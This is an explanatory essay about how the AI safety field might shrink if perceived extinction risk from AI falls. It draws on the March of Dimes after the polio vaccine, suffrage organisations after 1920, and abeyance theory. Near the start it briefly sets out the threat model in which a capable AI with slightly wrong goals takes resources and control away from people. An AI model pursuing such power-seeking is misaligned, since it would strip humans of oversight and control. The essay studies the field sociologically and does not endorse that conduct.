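# What happens to AI safety talent when perceived catastrophic risk falls

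## How a threat recruits people and how it can fade

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Much of the work is technical. Researchers test whether a model can help someone make a dangerous compound, study the inner workings of neural networks (interpretability), and design ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are (scalable oversight). Others draft rules for companies and governments. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms and privacy breaches. They also show that many people in the field speak and act on a narrower definition, in which the goal is to avert catastrophe from future systems.

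The narrower definition reflects where the field came from. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated very capable AI as a threat to humanity's existence. It also stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The argument that persuades many entrants goes roughly as follows. As AI systems improve, they will pursue longer-range goals with less supervision. Developers cannot yet specify those goals reliably, and nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system with slightly wrong goals would have reason to take resources and control away from people. Someone who finds this likely has a motive to change jobs. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman did so in the summer of 2026, straight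 after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) reports that Tsimerman feared AI could kill everyone, and also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. Not everyone is motivated by fear of extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research, finds a broad range of motives, many of them to do with making present systems reliable.

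What would people like Tsimerman do if they came to think the danger much smaller? In late 2026 the question was hypothetical, as some published estimates of the danger were still high. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. A month earlier, CBS News (2026) had reported an estimate of more than 10% in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The nearest evidence is what people who had organised around other threats did once those threats faded: a vaccine ended the polio epidemics, the Cold War ended, and forecasts of scarcity failed.

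### Perceived risk, p(doom) and timelines

Perceived risk is how likely and how bad a group of people believes a threat to be, whatever its true size. People in AI safety often reduce it to one number, p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. But people define p(doom) differently. Some count only extinction, while others include any future in which humanity permanently loses control. Some mean this century, others mean the next ten years, and some assume that somebody will build superhuman AI. One forum writer gave a figure of 80%, then 20–40% a week later. The writer thought AI was no less likely than before, but had decided that a world in which a few owners of AI ruled everyone else would be terrible without being doom.

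Leaders in AI safety give high but widely varying estimates of existential risk. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. AI researchers in general give lower estimates. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asked about a similar outcome within a hundred years, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk. Part of the gap is due to selection, because people who think the danger is small seldom make a career of working on it, and the organisers of the 2026 meeting invited people to discuss exactly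 this danger. One critic estimated that the group they invited from represents perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI of a stated ability will arrive, not of how dangerous it will be. The same 59 leaders gave the year by which they saw an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median answer was 2033. Those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation (0.25 squared). A researcher can therefore move their forecast back ten years without changing their p(doom). The later date may still change what they think is worth doing. Respondents who expected such AI after 2032 leaned towards spending less on the risk of AI itself seizing control, while those with earlier dates leaned towards spending more.

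### Five ways in which perceived risk falls

Perceived risk can fall for reasons that have little in common:

- Someone removes the threat. A council replaces the lead pipes in a street, and the residents' committee that campaigned about the water has won.
- The threat recedes through outside events. Rain ends a long drought and the volunteers who watched for wildfires go home, although their patrols did nothing to bring the rain and next summer may be dry.
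- Better evidence lowers the estimate. A doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray, and a sharper scan shows an old scar. The patient was never in the danger they feared.
- A predicted date passes. Forecasters announce a storm for Thursday, and on Friday the boards are still on the windows under a clear sky.
- Attention moves elsewhere while the danger stays. A family that meant to replace its old wiring finds a leak in the roof, spends the money there and stops talking about the wiring.

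Of these examples, only the pipes and the rain make anyone safer. The scan corrects a belief about the danger, and the leak leaves the wiring as dangerous as before. The storm is harder to classify because the forecasters were wrong that it would arrive on Thursday but may still be right that it is coming. Anyone with a reason to keep their windows boarded up can therefore say that the storm has slowed down.

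All five could happen with AI. A training method shown to keep very capable systems under control would be like the new pipes, if people trusted the demonstration. A war or slump that stopped data centre construction would be more like the rain. A missed date would probably cause the most argument. Someone who expected superhuman AI in 2027 and had not seen it by 2030 could conclude that the danger was exaggerated or that the timeline was a few years too short, and the missed date alone would not settle which.

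How the perceived risk falls also affects what members can claim afterwards. The residents' committee can cite its success when it goes back to the council about the playground. People who spent years warning about what turned out to be a scar have no such success to cite, and may have to explain themselves to their donors. When attention drifts, members may be as worried as ever and lose only their audience and donors.

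### What keeps a person in a cause

Whether someone leaves a cause when the threat fades depends on what else the cause gives them. In 1961 the political scientists Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson sorted the rewards that organisations offer into three kinds. Purposive rewards come from belief in the aim, such as the satisfaction of helping to prevent something terrible. Solidary rewards come from the other members, such as friendship and belonging. Material rewards are money and things with a monetary value. Clark and Wilson counted the prestige of membership as solidary, but in a research field professional standing leads to job offers, so it is simpler to count it as material.

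People's accounts of joining AI safety show how closely belief and friendship can mix. Asya Bergal, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, describes a 2023 survey by her employer Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field. It asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four main influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Yudkowsky's writing came up in 11% of answers. The survey was meant to assess the funder's own grants, and what leads people to join is not necessarily what makes them stay, so the percentages are weak evidence of why people stay. Bergal's account of one person, Adam, is more informative. He had long thought superintelligence frightening but remote. At Harvard he joined a reading group on AI safety, made most of his close friends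 there, and grew surer that the problem was urgent as language models improved. It would be hard for anyone, including Adam, to say how much of his conviction came from the models' progress and how much from his friends. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* makes the same point about the whole field, describing a community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other.

The decision to stay can be written as a sum. Let B stand for the reward from belief in the aim, T for ties to other members, P for pay and standing, and A for everything that the best alternative offers, its own cause and colleagues included, less the trouble of moving. A person stays as long as

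B + T + P > A.

If a researcher's rewards, measured in common units, are 40 for B, 20 for T and 30 for P, her current job is worth 90 to her. Her best alternative is worth 50. New evidence then cuts B, her belief term, by nine tenths to 4. Her total falls to 54, so she still stays, but her margin over the alternative has shrunk from 40 to 4. She might now accept an outside offer that she would have ignored a year ago, and her colleagues may attribute her departure to the salary.

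Small changes to the figures give other results. In each row belief falls from 40 to 4 and the alternative is worth 50.

| Person | Ties | Pay and standing | Total before | Total after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with few friends in the field | 5 | 30 | 75 | 39 | Leaves |
| First researcher, after donors also lose interest | 20 | 30, then 20 | 90 | 44 | Leaves |
| Student who is thinking of joining | 0 | 25 | 65 | 29 | Never joins |

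Donors matter because the three rewards are not independent. A person who quietly lowers their estimate of the risk keeps the same salary and friends. If the whole field and its funders lower their estimates together, grants shrink and friends begin to leave, so all three rewards fall at once. Evidence about lone doubters who stayed may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when the whole field becomes less alarmed.

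It is also uncertain how closely B follows p(doom). According to Gowers, the reasoning behind Tsimerman's new institute is that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. If the risk and the achievable reduction were both ten times smaller, the expected number would still be more than 800,000, and someone who chooses work by this arithmetic might feel nearly as strong a duty as before. But someone who reasons this way also has grounds to switch to other dangers. By Bergal's account, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the training programme MATS, went from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI risk. People who want to prevent the worst catastrophe, whichever it is, may leave AI safety without giving up that aim.

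Resignations are a poor guide to whether perceived risk has fallen, because a person can leave an employer when their fear has grown. CBS News reported that the Anthropic researcher who gave the figure of more than 10% spoke after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns.

### How a field shrinks when nobody leaves early

Individual decisions add up to the size of a field through simple bookkeeping. The people in it at a given time are a stock. Each year some enter (the intake) and some go (the exits), so that

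next year's size = this year's size + intake − exits.

When a threat fades, a field can lose more than half its people through lower recruitment alone, even if nobody leaves earlier than they otherwise would. Suppose one in ten people in a field of 1,000 leaves each year, through retirement, illness or the end of a contract, and 100 newcomers keep its size steady. If the threat fades and only 40 people join each year while the exit rate stays the same, the field has 940 people after one year, about 750 after five and about 610 after ten. It settles towards 400, which is the yearly intake divided by the exit rate (40 ÷ 0.1).

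Intake is likely to react first. Newcomers, like the student in the table, have no friends in the field yet and little standing to lose, so they join mostly because they believe in the threat. AI safety is unusually exposed to this because it recruits so many people relative to its size. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* puts the field at over a thousand full-time workers in 2025 and cites two training organisations' estimate of around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 alone. Many fellows will not find or want a permanent job in the field, but with this many recruits, a loss of alarm could show in applications to the training programmes well before it showed in resignations.

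### The groups that are easy to find

Three bodies of research are relevant to what happens after a threat fades. The first covers goal displacement, in which an organisation comes to serve its own survival instead of its founding aim, and the closely related process of goal succession, in which it openly adopts a new aim once the old one is achieved or irrelevant. The second covers abeyance, in which a small committed core keeps a movement alive while it lacks mass support. The third covers disengagement, or how individuals stop taking part, whether or not they have changed their minds.

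All of this evidence is open to survivorship bias, because groups that dissolved are harder to observe than groups that lasted. Suppose that 100 groups lose their threat, and that 80 dissolve while 20 find something else to do. Thirty years later, a historian finds all 20 survivors, which have offices and archives, but only five of the 80 that dissolved, because only those five left papers in a library. The historian reports a survival rate of 80% (20 of 25) when the true rate was 20%.

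The same error can affect figures about people. A poll of attendees at a meeting on existential risk misses the researcher who decided the danger was slight and went back to writing software. If many such people left, the average p(doom) of those who remained would rise even if none of them had changed their mind. Only a survey of people who left could show how many did so for this reason.

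## The polio foundation after the vaccine

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis is one of the few charities to have removed the threat it set out to fight. Infantile paralysis was the common name for polio, a viral disease that mostly struck children and paralysed or killed some of them. President Franklin D. Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to polio in 1921, launched the foundation in January 1938. It survives as the March of Dimes, a charity for the health of mothers and babies, and people usually tell its story as a success. Its survival does not show whether the people who had fought polio stayed, because an organisation can continue while its people change.

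The foundation relied on small donations. In its first month, the comedian Eddie Cantor asked Americans to send dimes to the White House, and 2,680,000 arrived, as Waxman (2018) recounts in *The Inspiring Depression-Era Story of How the 'March of Dimes' Got Its Name*. Roosevelt's former law partner, Basil O'Connor, ran the foundation and built a network of 3,100 county chapters. Volunteers did nearly all of the chapters' work, according to the March of Dimes's published history of itself. The foundation helped polio patients pay for their care, trained physiotherapists and funded research on viruses.

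The foundation funded researchers including Jonas Salk, who began developing a vaccine at the University of Pittsburgh in 1951. A field trial in 1954 involved 1.8 million schoolchildren, and on 12 April 1955 the investigators announced that the vaccine was safe and effective. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952, the worst year, to fewer than 1,000 by 1962.

Contributions to the foundation began to fall in 1954, before anyone knew the result of the trial, according to *Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025), a study of the foundation's archives. The foundation was by then describing polio as almost beaten. Yet the polio rate that year was still above 20 per 100,000 people, compared with 1.3 in 1938, by the figures Waxman cites. The perceived risk had nevertheless fallen, and the foundation's own publicity had probably helped to lower it.

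### The choice of a new aim

O'Connor had expected this problem. In 1951 he told Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the Red Cross, that he felt like the head of General Motors with a car about to become obsolete. He asked Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes the planning that followed.

The foundation could close, fight polio in other countries, or take on a different problem. O'Connor rejected closure, saying it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to disband an organisation with so much experience and popularity. Polio abroad does not appear in Baghdady and Maddock's account of the planning, and it was Rotary International, a network of service clubs, that joined the global fight in 1979. The omission makes sense given how the foundation raised money. Glasser drew up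 28 criteria for a new programme. An essential one was that the problem should threaten people of every class in every region of the country, because such a threat suited an appeal for small gifts. Polio would not have met this criterion once it had become rare in the United States.

The foundation's remaining option was to change its aim, and it researched that option with unusual care. In early 1954 Gallup polled 2,000 members of the public on what they knew about the foundation and which other health problems mattered to them. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and another 1,000 members of the public. The researchers concluded that the foundation could probably expand into other health work if it kept its local chapters and its middle-class volunteers. Glasser then compiled statistics on disease and disability and found 16 areas that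 needed urgent attention, including alcoholism and juvenile delinquency.

The leaders settled the matter at a meeting in the Bahamas in November 1956. They turned down old age partly because O'Connor thought it would not interest the chapters. Mental illness was widespread, but so little was known about preventing it that they could not think of useful work for volunteers. Arthritis and birth defects looked better because both crippled children and called for rehabilitation much like that for polio. The leaders also thought a virus might cause arthritis, so the foundation might be able to use its virus research.

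The leaders also considered what would give donors hope. Dron quotes a 1954 letter in which Glasser told O'Connor that people often gave out of "fantasy hope", and that a new programme needed only a slight promise that research would one day reduce the problem, even if that day was far off. Medical need counted too, since Glasser looked for illnesses that other agencies had neglected, but the leaders were also choosing a threat to suit their existing supporters.

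In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the organisation, now called the National Foundation, would work on birth defects and arthritis as well as polio. He described it as a "flexible force" that could meet new health problems.

### A decade of falling income

Supporters did not follow the foundation into arthritis and birth defects as the surveys had suggested they would. Income fell from a peak of more than $64 million in 1954 to $35 million in 1958, and contributions did not begin to rise again until 1965. People thought of arthritis as a complaint of old age and knew little about birth defects, since families tended to hide affected children. O'Connor thought the public had identified the March of Dimes with polio for so long that its income declined along with the disease.

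By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for this care but stopped in 1960. Headquarters also began merging chapters to save money. Baghdady and Maddock write that many volunteers found the end of patient aid wrenching, that chapters resisted the mergers, and that "an unexpected number of volunteers left", though they don't say how many.

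The foundation recovered by giving its chapters new work and then narrowing its aim. By late 1964 it had helped set up hospital treatment centres, 51 for birth defects and 27 for arthritis. Hundreds of chapters pooled their scarce money to support the centres, because volunteers who had once helped polio patients wanted to help someone directly again. In 1964 the foundation handed arthritis over to a strengthened Arthritis Foundation and concentrated on birth defects. The next year's campaign brought the first increase in public contributions in a decade.

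The charity later took on premature birth, launching a campaign against it in 2003 and adding it to its mission statement in 2005. The campaign aimed to cut the rate of premature births by at least 15% by 2010, but the rate kept rising, and the charity extended the campaign to 2020. Dron observes that birth defects proved harder to eliminate than germs, which secured the programme's future. The same is true of premature birth, so the new aims were unlikely to leave the charity without work again.

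Baghdady and Maddock compare the organisation in the year it changed its aim with the one they knew fifty years later:

| | 1958 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters | 3,100 | 52 |
| Volunteers | more than 80,000 | more than 3 million |
| Revenue, in dollars of the time | $35 million | more than $244 million |

The table's figures are hard to compare, so the enormous growth in support they suggest is uncertain. Baghdady and Maddock do not define "volunteer". Their 1958 figure comes to about 26 people per chapter, which seems to cover only regular workers. The March of Dimes history credits the defeat of polio to millions of volunteers, presumably counting everyone who ever collected money door to door. The 2008 figure may well include people who took part in a sponsored walk, since walks had become the charity's main public event. According to the encyclopedia article *The March of Dimes Foundation*,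 the 52 chapters had 213 divisions beneath them in 2000, so the local network had shrunk by less than the table implies. Consumer prices rose more than sevenfold between 1958 and 2008, so in real terms the charity's 2008 revenue was about the same as in 1958 and roughly half its 1954 peak.

### Why Sills expected the foundation to survive

Before the foundation had announced a new aim, the sociologist David Sills predicted that it would survive. His book *The Volunteers* (1957) drew on the Columbia interviews, in which volunteers described how they had joined and what they thought the foundation was for. Most had joined because somebody asked them to. Sills called those with personal experience of the disease Polio Veterans, and sorted the others into Humanitarians, Good Citizens and Joiners. A Good Citizen who collected for polio because the town expected it of people like her could collect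 for another cause the next year. Sills also listed a lack of definite tasks among the reasons members of an association become inactive.

Sills concluded that the foundation would adjust well to success because its volunteers had already turned it into "something other than a special purpose association". About ten years later, in his part of Banton and Sills's encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations*, he judged that his prediction had been correct. In 1967 the foundation was still a successful health charity.

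The verdict is fair if the prediction was about the organisation, but less convincing as an account of the volunteers. Around 1960 many chapters still regarded themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation", and Baghdady and Maddock conclude that the leaders had not anticipated how hard it would be for volunteers and the public to adjust to a new mission. Some volunteers may have left for reasons Sills would have recognised. The end of patient aid took away their task, and the mergers broke up the local groups in which they had done it. Sills's evidence could not have settled the matter. The Columbia researchers talked to chapter leaders, who were probably more attached to the foundation than the average collector. They also did so while polio was still a danger, and what people said about their loyalty then was a weak guide to what they would do five years later.

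### Goal displacement and goal succession

In Sills's account, goal displacement often starts when people set up procedures to reach a goal and then come to value the procedures for their own sake. Officials who would lose pay or status if the organisation closed have a further reason to put its survival first. The sociologist Peter Blau observed goal succession in two government agencies in the 1950s, which adopted new goals as they achieved their old ones. He argued that an organisation needs a new goal at that point to justify its existence and give its members a reason to stay.

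O'Connor's public announcement makes the polio foundation a case of goal succession, but his reasons are closer to goal displacement, because he started from the conviction that the organisation was too valuable to lose and then looked for a disease to fit it. Succession and displacement can be hard to tell apart in practice, and neither concept explains much about whether members stay. Studies of two older American movements are more informative about that.

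The Townsend movement arose during the Depression of the 1930s to demand that the government pay every old person a monthly pension, which was supposed to revive the economy. Then the Depression ended, and private pension plans spread. In *Organizational Transformation* (1955), Messinger examined what became of the movement's organisation. He observed that such organisations may remain intact long after their movements have lost impetus. The Townsend organisation turned to providing recreation for old people and supported itself through retail sales. According to Banton and Sills's summary, it could no longer recruit effectively, and its membership fell sharply. The case suggests that leaders will work to keep an organisation alive after its cause has faded, while most members drift away and few replace them. Those who remain need another reason to come, such as company.

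The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had a different fate. It campaigned against alcohol from 1874 and had 150,000 members by 1892 (*The Woman's Christian Temperance Union*). The union backed the constitutional amendment that established national Prohibition in 1920. Prohibition was repealed in 1933, and drinking became respectable among the middle classes that had once supplied the union's members. For *Social Structure and Moral Reform*, Gusfield (1955) read the union's journals and reports, interviewed its leaders and traced the social standing of local leaders from 1885 to 1950. Before Prohibition, the union had presented temperance as a way to help the poor. After repeal, its doctrine came to express moral indignation at upper-middle-class life, and its local leaders came from lower down the social scale.

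Banton and Sills record no change in the union's size, so a headcount would not have shown this change. Hardly anyone who led a local branch in 1885 can still have led one in 1950, so much of the change must have come through recruitment, as women of higher standing stopped joining and others took their places. The union kept its cause while the public gave it up, and the kind of people it could attract changed.

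*Social Movement Organizations*, a 1966 article by the sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash, predicted that a group with a specific aim would be more likely to vanish after success than one with a broad aim. Zald and Ash expected groups to last longer if they had their own ties to supporters, rather than having been set up by other organisations, and if members came for one another's company as well as the cause. They distinguished inclusive organisations, which ask little of their members and let them belong to other groups, from exclusive ones, which demand much time and loyalty. They expected inclusive organisations to fade faster, because their members have other commitments to turn to, and exclusive ones to adopt new aims more readily.

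The polio foundation fits these rules only partly. It had a specific aim and asked most supporters for just a few coins or an evening's collecting, both of which suggest it would end quickly. Yet it survived, perhaps because it had its own chapters across the country and leaders who had begun planning years before the vaccine arrived. Its donors behaved more as Zald and Ash would have expected. They had given little at a time and could easily stop, and income fell by almost half in four years.

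### Did the same people stay?

Some people certainly stayed, including O'Connor, who led the organisation until his death in 1972. A Utah newspaper reported in *Show Tells Of New Fields For The National Foundation Work* that two county volunteer leaders came back from a televised briefing by O'Connor calling the wider programme an exciting new concept. But that was at the launch, before the foundation stopped paying for patients and merged chapters, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that people like them were still there in 1965.

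Nobody seems to have counted how many of the polio foundation's volunteers stayed after the vaccine. The obvious test would be to compare the names of chapter officers in, say, 1955 and 1965, but Baghdady and Maddock, who worked from the foundation's archives, do not report one. The 2008 figure of three million volunteers can't be used to estimate how many stayed, because almost all of them had never worked for the polio foundation. Even if only one volunteer in twenty had left each year, fewer than 8% of those from 1958 would have remained after fifty years (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077), and age and death would have removed most of them anyway.

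The foundation therefore succeeded as an organisation, after a bad decade. The evidence suggests that many of the original volunteers left, but the number is unknown. The foundation was also in a favourable position, because it was rich and popular, could take credit for the vaccine, and had several years' warning. A group would have less to offer its members if the threat merely turned out to be smaller than they had feared.

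Volunteers are an imperfect guide to what paid researchers would do, because they had their livelihoods elsewhere and could leave easily. The foundation's experts are a closer parallel to the staff of an AI safety organisation. When its aim changed, the foundation knew little about arthritis or birth defects, so O'Connor hired the rheumatologist William Clark and the anaesthesiologist Virginia Apgar, who had devised the standard score for the health of newborn babies. Not all the polio scientists had to leave, because virus research stayed in the programme and the foundation helped to build and run the Salk Institute in California, a centre for general biological research. But specialists did not always follow the foundation to new aims. When it gave up arthritis in 1964, Clark left to become president of the Arthritis Foundation.

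## American women's organisations after the vote was won

American women had campaigned for the vote since a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. The Nineteenth Amendment guaranteed it in August 1920. The campaigners then had to decide what to do next, as the polio foundation would 35 years later. Two national organisations claimed the credit. The National American Woman Suffrage Association, led by Carrie Chapman Catt, had lobbied politicians patiently, mostly one state at a time. The National Woman's Party was smaller and more militant. Its leader, Alice Paul, had trained with the suffragettes in Britain and broke with the association in 1914. Her followers picketed the White House during the First World War, and some were imprisoned for picketing.

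The National American Woman Suffrage Association grew from about 7,000 members to more than two million, according to the Oregon Secretary of State. In 1920 its leaders turned it into the League of Women Voters, which taught new voters about candidates and issues and lobbied for laws on child labour and welfare. Historians usually put the League's early membership at a tenth of the association's or less. That implies about 1.8 million women dropped out once they had the vote. However, the two million figure was the association's own claim, and many of those members may have done little.

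The National Woman's Party had 50,000 members during the campaign according to *Tactics and Techniques of the National Woman's Party Suffrage Campaign*, or 60,000 according to the sociologist Verta Taylor. It had about 4,000 by 1945 and only 1,400 by 1952. Both the mass organisation and the militant one therefore seem to have lost at least nine tenths of their members. The party's figures do not show how quickly members left, but Hodgkin and McClain report in *Toward Equal Rights* that many women retired from the party in the first years after the victory.

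### A new aim that divided old allies

Paul was studying for a law degree when members asked her what the party should do next. In January 1921 she announced that the party would work to remove women's remaining legal disadvantages, and in 1923 it began a campaign for an equal rights amendment to the Constitution. This was goal succession, but Paul went about it differently from Basil O'Connor, who had looked for an illness that would suit the polio foundation's volunteers and donors. Her aim set the party against most other women's organisations. Reformers had spent twenty years winning laws to protect women at work, and they feared the amendment would undo those laws. In March 1922 ten organisations held a mass meeting to protest against the party's bills.

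The party also turned away possible recruits. At its convention in February 1921, Black women from twenty states asked it to press Congress to investigate whether Southern states were keeping Black women from voting. The party largely ignored the request, a failure that Hodgkin and McClain count among its major shortcomings. For these women the original problem remained, so they had good reason to keep campaigning.

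### What the two papers printed

Faupel (2010), in *The Transformation of the U.S. Feminist Movement, 1910-2005*, compared the two organisations through their periodicals from 1910 to 1930. The association's paper was the *Woman Citizen*. The party published *The Suffragist* until early 1921 and *Equal Rights* from 1923. Faupel recorded whether each article stated a political aim and whether it named an opponent. A sixteen-item index measured how far the writer appealed to women as a group (positive scores) or to the individual woman and her own success (negative scores).

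| | Association's paper | Party's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with a political aim | Over 92% in 1924, 20% by 1930 | 83% in spring 1920, 44% that autumn, 77% in spring 1923 |
| Articles naming an opponent | 30–50% until 1921, almost none by 1930 | 72% in 1920, about a quarter in 1921 |
| Group or individual appeal | Mostly individual from the end of 1924 | 1.33 in spring 1920, −0.31 that autumn, positive again from 1923 |

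The party's paper changed within months of the victory. Its writers turned to art, fashion and the mental health of the modern housewife, and then publication stopped for two years. When the paper resumed, with the new amendment to promote, it again appealed to women as a group. The association's paper barely changed at first. It lost its political character later in the decade, as the causes its readers had hoped to advance with their votes were defeated. The Supreme Court struck down a federal law against child labour in 1922 and minimum wages for women in 1923. That year, War Department officials also produced a chart linking leading women's organisations to international socialism, and right-wing groups spread it widely.

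In *The pitfalls of winning*, Faupel (2010) explains the difference by the number of aims each organisation had. Catt's association wanted the vote partly as a means to peace and better labour laws, so 1920 was only a partial victory. For the party it was a total victory, because its leaders had no other aim ready. Faupel concludes more generally that single-issue organisations respond faster and more sharply to a changed environment than organisations with several issues. These labels are debatable, because the Oregon Secretary of State describes the association, too, as primarily devoted to winning the vote, so both organisations could be called single-issue. They clearly differed in 1920 in whether their members had other work to turn to immediately.

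The finding rests on two organisations that also differed in size, tactics and exposure to the attacks on supposed socialists. The party's paper averaged only eleven articles a quarter in 1920 and 1921, so a few pieces on fashion could change its scores substantially. The scores also don't measure membership. The party's slump was brief, and by the late 1920s its paper was more political than the association's. This suggests that a group with one aim can recover after achieving it if its leaders quickly find another.

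### A small party in a hostile country

In *Social Movement Continuity* (1989), Taylor examined how the women's movement got from the suffrage campaign to the 1960s. Using archives and interviews with women who had been active between 1945 and the 1960s, she found that the National Woman's Party had kept going throughout. Scholars had tended to treat the feminism of the 1960s as though it had no predecessors.

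Those years were hard for feminists. *Modern Woman: The Lost Sex* (1947), a widely quoted book by Ferdinand Lundberg and Marynia Farnham, described them as severe neurotics responsible for the problems of American society. According to Taylor, only the party still called itself "feminist".

Taylor called the party's condition abeyance. She took the word from the sociologist Ephraim Mizruchi, who used it to describe how societies keep order by absorbing people at the margins. Taylor applied it to marginalised activists and the survival of their protest. Taylor and Crossley (2022), in *Abeyance*, define it as a holding pattern in which a movement sustains itself in a hostile environment and so links one stage of mobilisation to the next. The process begins when a mass movement loses its influence and its most active members become isolated. If they have few other outlets for their skills, a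 small organisation can give them a refuge and keep them together.

### Five features of a group that lasts

Taylor identified five features that help such a group survive. *Abeyance structure* (Johsua, 2009) describes how each one holds people together, and the party's history shows how each could also keep people out.

Long-term activists come first in the theory because a declining organisation does better with a few people who stay for decades than with many who come and go. Those who stay preserve skills and contacts that would otherwise have to be rebuilt every few years. But they also age, and without younger recruits the party could not outlive them. A woman who picketed the White House at 25 in 1917 was 55 in 1947.

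Members who were strongly committed to the aim did not move to other causes when success looked remote and the work brought few rewards. Their commitment also made the aim hard to change. Paul's followers campaigned for the same amendment for more than forty years, although this lost them allies in the labour movement, and Taylor found that their loyalty left them somewhat alienated and isolated.

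Because the party was exclusive, it needed few people to keep going, and those few agreed with one another. One member wrote that no mass appeal would ever attract the right type of woman and called the party an "elect body". This exclusivity directly limited recruitment. In 1947 and again in 1953, members quarrelled over whether to expand. The leaders preferred a small vanguard, and the party lost people in the disputes.

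Central control gave the party the stability and expertise to keep up a minimum of activity in the worst years. It also let national leaders stop state branches from recruiting more widely. A letter circulated among members in 1947 accused Paul of treating her own circle as an elite and everyone else as "the commonfolk".

A shared culture helped members make sense of a life most Americans thought odd. They had friends with the same values and a history to be proud of. Newcomers, such as a woman who joined in 1950, probably found it harder to fit in because they lacked the memories of picketing and prison that could bind the veterans together.

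In terms of the earlier sum (B + T + P > A), these features protect the reward members get from belief and strengthen their ties to one another. The theory also depends on A, the value of the best alternative, being low. Activists who can easily use their skills elsewhere have less need of a refuge, and an AI researcher with offers from several companies has much better alternatives than an ageing feminist had in 1950.

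The party had all five features, but the number of active members it listed still fell from 627 in 1947 to 200 in 1952, a loss of about 20% a year. General membership fell by about 14% a year between 1945 and 1952. The quarrel of 1947 may explain some of the difference, but the most involved members do not seem to have been the most likely to stay.

### What the party passed on

A mass movement formed again in the 1960s, and some of its members came from the National Woman's Party. Activists founded the National Organization for Women (NOW) in 1966, and four of the ten people who signed its original statement of purpose were party members. They brought contacts with other feminists and with sympathetic politicians. NOW endorsed the equal rights amendment in 1967, 44 years after the party began campaigning for it. It also adopted the party's methods, such as letter-writing campaigns and pressure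 on political parties. Lobbyists for the amendment met at the party's Washington headquarters in the 1970s.

Taylor also credits the party with a crucial part in two events, but its influence on both is open to dispute. One was President Kennedy's creation of a Commission on the Status of Women in 1961. According to Faupel, Esther Peterson, a Labor Department official, proposed the commission partly to draw support away from the equal rights amendment, which the unions opposed. If so, the party mattered mainly as a rival Peterson wanted to outflank. The other was the ban on sex discrimination in employment in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Congressman Howard Smith added the ban, and the usual story is that he hoped it would defeat the bill. Taylor and the historian Leila Rupp point out that the party had lobbied hard for the change and that Smith had long supported rights for white women.

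The movement had other sources. More women were going to college and taking paid work, several government officials quietly helped feminist groups, and many radical feminists had learned to organise in the civil rights movement. A party with 200 active members in 1952 probably did more to shape the new movement's agenda and speed its start than to cause it.

Later research looked beyond single organisations. In *Social movement communities and cycles of protest*, Staggenborg (1998) studied the women's movement in Bloomington, Indiana, where a wider community kept activists involved after the protests of the 1960s and 1970s died down. This community included people who belonged to no campaign group and places such as feminist health clinics. Staggenborg expected commitment to last longest among people for whom activism was a form of personal expression. They often stay active after their organisation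 folds, though sometimes in a different movement. People who join because of a local crisis are more likely to return to their former lives when it ends.

Nancy Whittier's *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements* examines the women's movement in Columbus, Ohio, between 1969 and 1992. She argues that people who join a movement together keep the identity they formed at the time, and that the movement changes as new entrants with different identities replace them. Newcomers changed the temperance union in a similar way after Prohibition.

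Johsua finds Taylor's theory ambiguous about whether the refuge is the old organisation itself or another body in which its members keep working. Both descriptions fit the Revolutionary Communist League, a French far-left party that grew rapidly during the protests of May 1968 and lost most of its activists in the 1980s. The members who stayed kept its offices and printing press running. Many of them also worked in trade unions and groups that campaigned on housing and unemployment, which kept their skills and contacts in use until the party revived in 1995. A count of the party's active members in 1990 would have missed much of this work.

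### How to tell a pause from an ending

Taylor started from a movement that had revived and looked back for the group that had kept it alive. This risks survivorship bias, since a committed core that led to nothing would not have attracted her attention. The Townsend pension movement also kept some loyal members after its cause had faded, but no mass movement later took up its plan. An observer in 1955 would have struggled to tell which of the two groups would see its movement revive.

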